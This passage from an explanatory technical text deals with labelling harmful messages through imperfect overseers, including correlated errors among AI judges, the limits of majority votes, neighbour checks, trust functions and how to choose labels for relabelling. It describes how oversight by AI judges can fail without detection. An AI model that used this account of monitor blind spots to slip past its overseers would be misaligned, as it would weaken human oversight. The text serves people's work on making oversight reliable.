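| Ever more | 100% | 50% | 100% |

With B, a larger panel eventually makes the labels worse, because its verdict approaches the wording rule. Dawid and Skene's method doesn't help, since all the overseers are equally good. It also overrates them, because any two overseers like B agree on 70.5% of messages, and overseers with independent errors would have to be 82% accurate to agree that often.

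A common way to summarise shared mistakes is the effective number of votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two overseers' errors. It estimates how many independent overseers would measure the average error rate as precisely as these n do. For overseers like B, ρ is about 0.30, so five of them are worth 2.3 votes and no number of them is worth more than 3.4. For C, the correlation is 0.11 and the limit is 9.3. The measure describes precision, though, and does not reveal whether a large panel ends up with the right answer.

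### How alike AI overseers' mistakes are

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found strongly correlated errors in AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%.

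Agreement among the judges was also weak evidence that they were right. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly less than the plain majority, and 89.5% on a second task, where the majority scored 88.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Some items were ambiguous, so the human majority may not always have been right, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

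*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) includes safety data. Its judges compared pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences for safety training. The table covers 300 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Majority vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 65% | 0.29 | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 65.3% |
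| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 68.0% |
| All eleven | 67% | 0.25 | 71.3% |

The three models from different companies made the most similar errors, and their majority vote was less accurate than the models were on average. Adding weaker models helped because they made different mistakes.

A correlation of 0.60 is too high for a harmless bias like C's. If judges of this kind err on 29% of pairs overall, and never more than half the time on any one pair, then two judges can both be wrong on at most 14.5% of pairs, and their errors can correlate by at most about 0.30. So either there are pairs that most such judges get wrong, as with B, or some reference labels are wrong and the judges are right. Distinguishing these explanations would require better labels.

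Other studies also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, which fits Goel and colleagues' finding that capable models make similar mistakes.

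Panels can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping. It estimates that they were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed each individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found almost no such difference, and the three most similar pairs of judges in that study came from different families. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest that shared training data and methods may cause correlated errors in AI research. Judges from different companies may share these too.

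A low correlation isn't proof of safety either. Hossain and colleagues simulated a group of judges with a shared weakness by reversing the reference answers on selected pairs. With 20% of answers reversed, nearly all majority verdicts on the reversed pairs were wrong. Yet the measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel seem more independent. A filter that counted only support from outside the weak group improved the selected labels by two to five percentage points, but a filter designed for errors common to the whole panel made them worse. No fixed rule was best in both cases, so they recommend choosing the rule using about 100 trusted labels.

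### Finding wrong labels among neighbours

Self-supervised features give developers another way to check labels, even with a single overseer. Messages with similar features usually have the same true class, so a developer can find each message's nearest neighbours in feature space and flag its label as suspicious if most of them have the opposite label. This check doesn't require training a classifier on the wrong labels first.

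With A's labels and many neighbours, this works very well. About 70% of a harmful message's neighbours are labelled "harmful", so the method flags the 30% of harmful messages that A labelled benign. In the earlier example of 4,000 messages, it would find all 1,200 mistakes. C's mistakes are harder to find. If a message's wording and content clash, only 55% of its neighbours have the right label, and a vote of 11 neighbours is right 63% of the time. Using more neighbours helps only while they remain similar to the message.

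The method fails on B's labels if the features record wording as well as harm. The neighbours of a polite harmful message are then mostly other polite harmful messages, 55% of which B labelled benign. The majority label is therefore "benign", so the method accepts B's 550 mistakes and flags the 450 correct labels. Over all 4,000 messages, it flags 1,000 labels, of which 900 are correct. If the developer discards them, label accuracy falls from 70% to 63%.

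A developer who compares each label with the prediction of a probe trained on B's labels gets the same result, because that probe also follows the wording. If the features recorded only harm, both methods would find every mistake. So neighbours can expose an error only when the mislabelled messages lie among correctly labelled ones in the feature space, and a probe avoids learning the error under the same condition.

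### What disagreement cannot reveal

Li and Cai prove that no method of comparing overseers can find an error that all of them share. If we add some function h to the truth and subtract it from every overseer's error, each overseer's labels stay the same, and so do the disagreements between them. Even unlimited unlabelled data therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

In the earlier notation, where u stands for harm and v for crude wording, B's labels average 0.4u + 0.5v and C's average 0.4u + 0.3v, a difference of 0.2v. A developer can see that B reacts more strongly to crude wording than C does, but not whether B's reaction is right, C's is right, or crude wording should not affect the labels at all.

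The disagreement is still useful, because it tells the developer what to ask. The developer can train a student on a weighted combination of the two overseers' labels, with weight w on B and 1 − w on C. The weights may be negative, and the student's output is

0.4u + (0.3 + 0.2w)·v.

With w = −1.5, the wording term disappears, so two biased overseers can produce an unbiased student if one is more biased than the other. To find this weight, the developer needs to know one number, the average of the true label times v, which is zero if harm is unrelated to wording. The developer can get this number from clean labels.

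How many are needed depends on the number of such unknown directions. With n clean labels, Li and Cai prove that the expected squared risk exceeds that of the best weighting by at most

v₀²·d/n,

where v₀² is a bound on the average squared clean label, here 1, and d measures how many directions remain unresolved. With m overseers, d is at most m − 1, because only differences between their students matter. In the example, 100 clean labels give an expected excess of 0.01. The student's verdicts are right as long as the estimate of the wording term is off by less than 0.4, which is four standard errors. The result is the same for a probe with ten features and one with 655,000.

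By contrast, the excess risk of a probe trained on clean labels alone grows with the effective dimension of the truth, roughly the number of feature directions that must be learned from the labels. In an idealised setting with normally distributed data, suppose this dimension is 200 and the noise variance is 0.5. Training on 1,000 clean labels alone then leaves an excess risk of at least 0.1. Using the same labels to combine three overseers, whose best combination has an excess risk of 0.02, gives a total of about 0.021. With enough clean labels, training on them alone becomes better, because its excess risk can fall below 0.02.

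These results cover squared loss and students whose output is linear in the labels, such as ridge regression on frozen features. They also don't help if every overseer has exactly B's bias, because the overseers' students are then identical and the developer has no better one to choose. The developer would have to use the clean labels to estimate a correction for wording directly, which requires already suspecting that wording affects the overseers' labels.

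Random sampling can also miss rare cases. If one in 1,000 messages is of a certain kind, a random sample of 500 clean labels has a 61% chance of including none of that kind. Li and Cai show that the resulting error can be large even when the average statistics of the overseers and the student look the same.

### Learning when to trust a model's labels

When the overseer is a model, its internal activations may indicate which of its answers are wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak supervisor's answer is correct from the supervisor's last-layer activations at the answer's final token. They trained the network on a dataset with true answers, applied it to the supervisor's labels on new data, and trained the student only on the labels the network scored highest.

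For general knowledge, they trained this network on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and used it on five other question sets. One supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, was right only 52.6% of the time, but 98% of the labels they kept were correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from students trained on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels, trusted labels or true labels.

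| Student and task | No training | Random weak labels | Trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, chess puzzles | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| OLMo2-13B, chess puzzles | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Trusted labels were nearly as good as true ones in most of these cases, though not for OLMo2 in chess. In one case they were better, partly because the filter changed which examples the student was trained on, tending to keep easier puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the remaining 4.7% of "wrong" moves with the official solutions, Qwen3-14B's score fell slightly to 43.6%, because some of those moves were good alternatives.

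To decide how many labels to keep, they propose checking a small sample from the new data. If a share r of the n checked labels above a trust threshold is wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The developer picks the lowest threshold at which the upper bound on the share of wrong labels is below a chosen limit. If 5% of the checked labels are wrong, the developer needs to check about 600 to show with 95% confidence that no more than 10% of all labels above the threshold are wrong. In one example with a 10% limit, the rule kept only 16% of the data. The guarantee applies to a threshold fixed in advance, so trying many thresholds on the same sample weakens it.

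The method has not been tested on safety data, and it worked less well when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs the overseer's activations, so it cannot be used with human raters. Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that filtering may amplify biases in the overseer's representations.

This could happen with overseer B. Suppose a trust function is given only the wording of a message and B's label. It would learn that B is right 90% of the time when the label goes against the wording and 63% of the time when it goes with it. If it keeps only the labels that go against the wording, all the remaining crude messages are labelled "benign" and all the polite ones "harmful". A student whose features record wording can fit these labels perfectly by reversing B's bias, but it will be right on only half of new messages. A developer should therefore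 check what kinds of example a filter removes as well as how many of the remaining labels are correct.

### Which of overseer B's labels to check

A developer with a limited budget would like to relabel the messages that B got wrong. In most of these, the wording clashes with the content, but the developer can't select such messages directly without knowing the true labels. The developer does have the wording, B's label and the score of a probe trained on B's labels. The table shows how useful each is for choosing which of the 4,000 messages to relabel.

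| Messages to relabel | Number | Share of B's labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 4,000 | 30% |
| Label disagrees with the probe | 1,000 | 10% |
| Label agrees with the probe | 3,000 | 37% |
| Probe's score is between 0.4 and 0.6 | 2,000 | 55% |

The probe's uncertain scores are the best guide to which messages to relabel. With enough training data, the probe scores polite harmful messages at 0.45 and crude benign ones at 0.55, because B labels them inconsistently. It scores all other messages at 0.05 or 0.95. If the developer relabels 20 of the uncertain messages, the new labels will show that the probe misclassified all 20. A probe that was right on at least half of the uncertain messages would get all 20 wrong in fewer than one in a million such samples.

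Correcting labels one by one and retraining would take a lot of work. The developer would have to check about 7% of the dataset to make correct labels the majority for every kind of message, even when choosing from the labels that agree with the probe. For a million messages, that is almost 70,000 checks, and the signal on the clashing messages would still be very weak.

Using the clean labels to reinterpret the probe's scores is much cheaper. They would show that crude messages scoring 0.55 are benign and polite ones scoring 0.45 are harmful. The developer can then set the alarm threshold at 0.75 for crude messages and 0.25 for polite ones. The probe no longer makes mistakes, although all its training labels came from B. A few dozen clean labels would be enough, because any threshold between 0.55 and 0.95 works for crude messages, and any between 0.05 and 0.45 works for polite ones.

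This depends on B being inconsistent. Some of the AI judges that Zhou and colleagues tested repeated a wrong verdict almost every time. If B mislabelled 95% of the clashing messages, the probe would score all polite messages 0.05, whether harmful or not. No threshold could then separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones, and the scores would not help locate B's errors.

The developer could then check polite messages that the probe passes. Harm is rare in real traffic, so this may take a long time. If one in 1,000 of these messages is harmful, the developer needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. Having experts write polite harmful requests and crude harmless ones may be cheaper, since they know the correct labels in advance, but they can only write examples of the patterns they think of.
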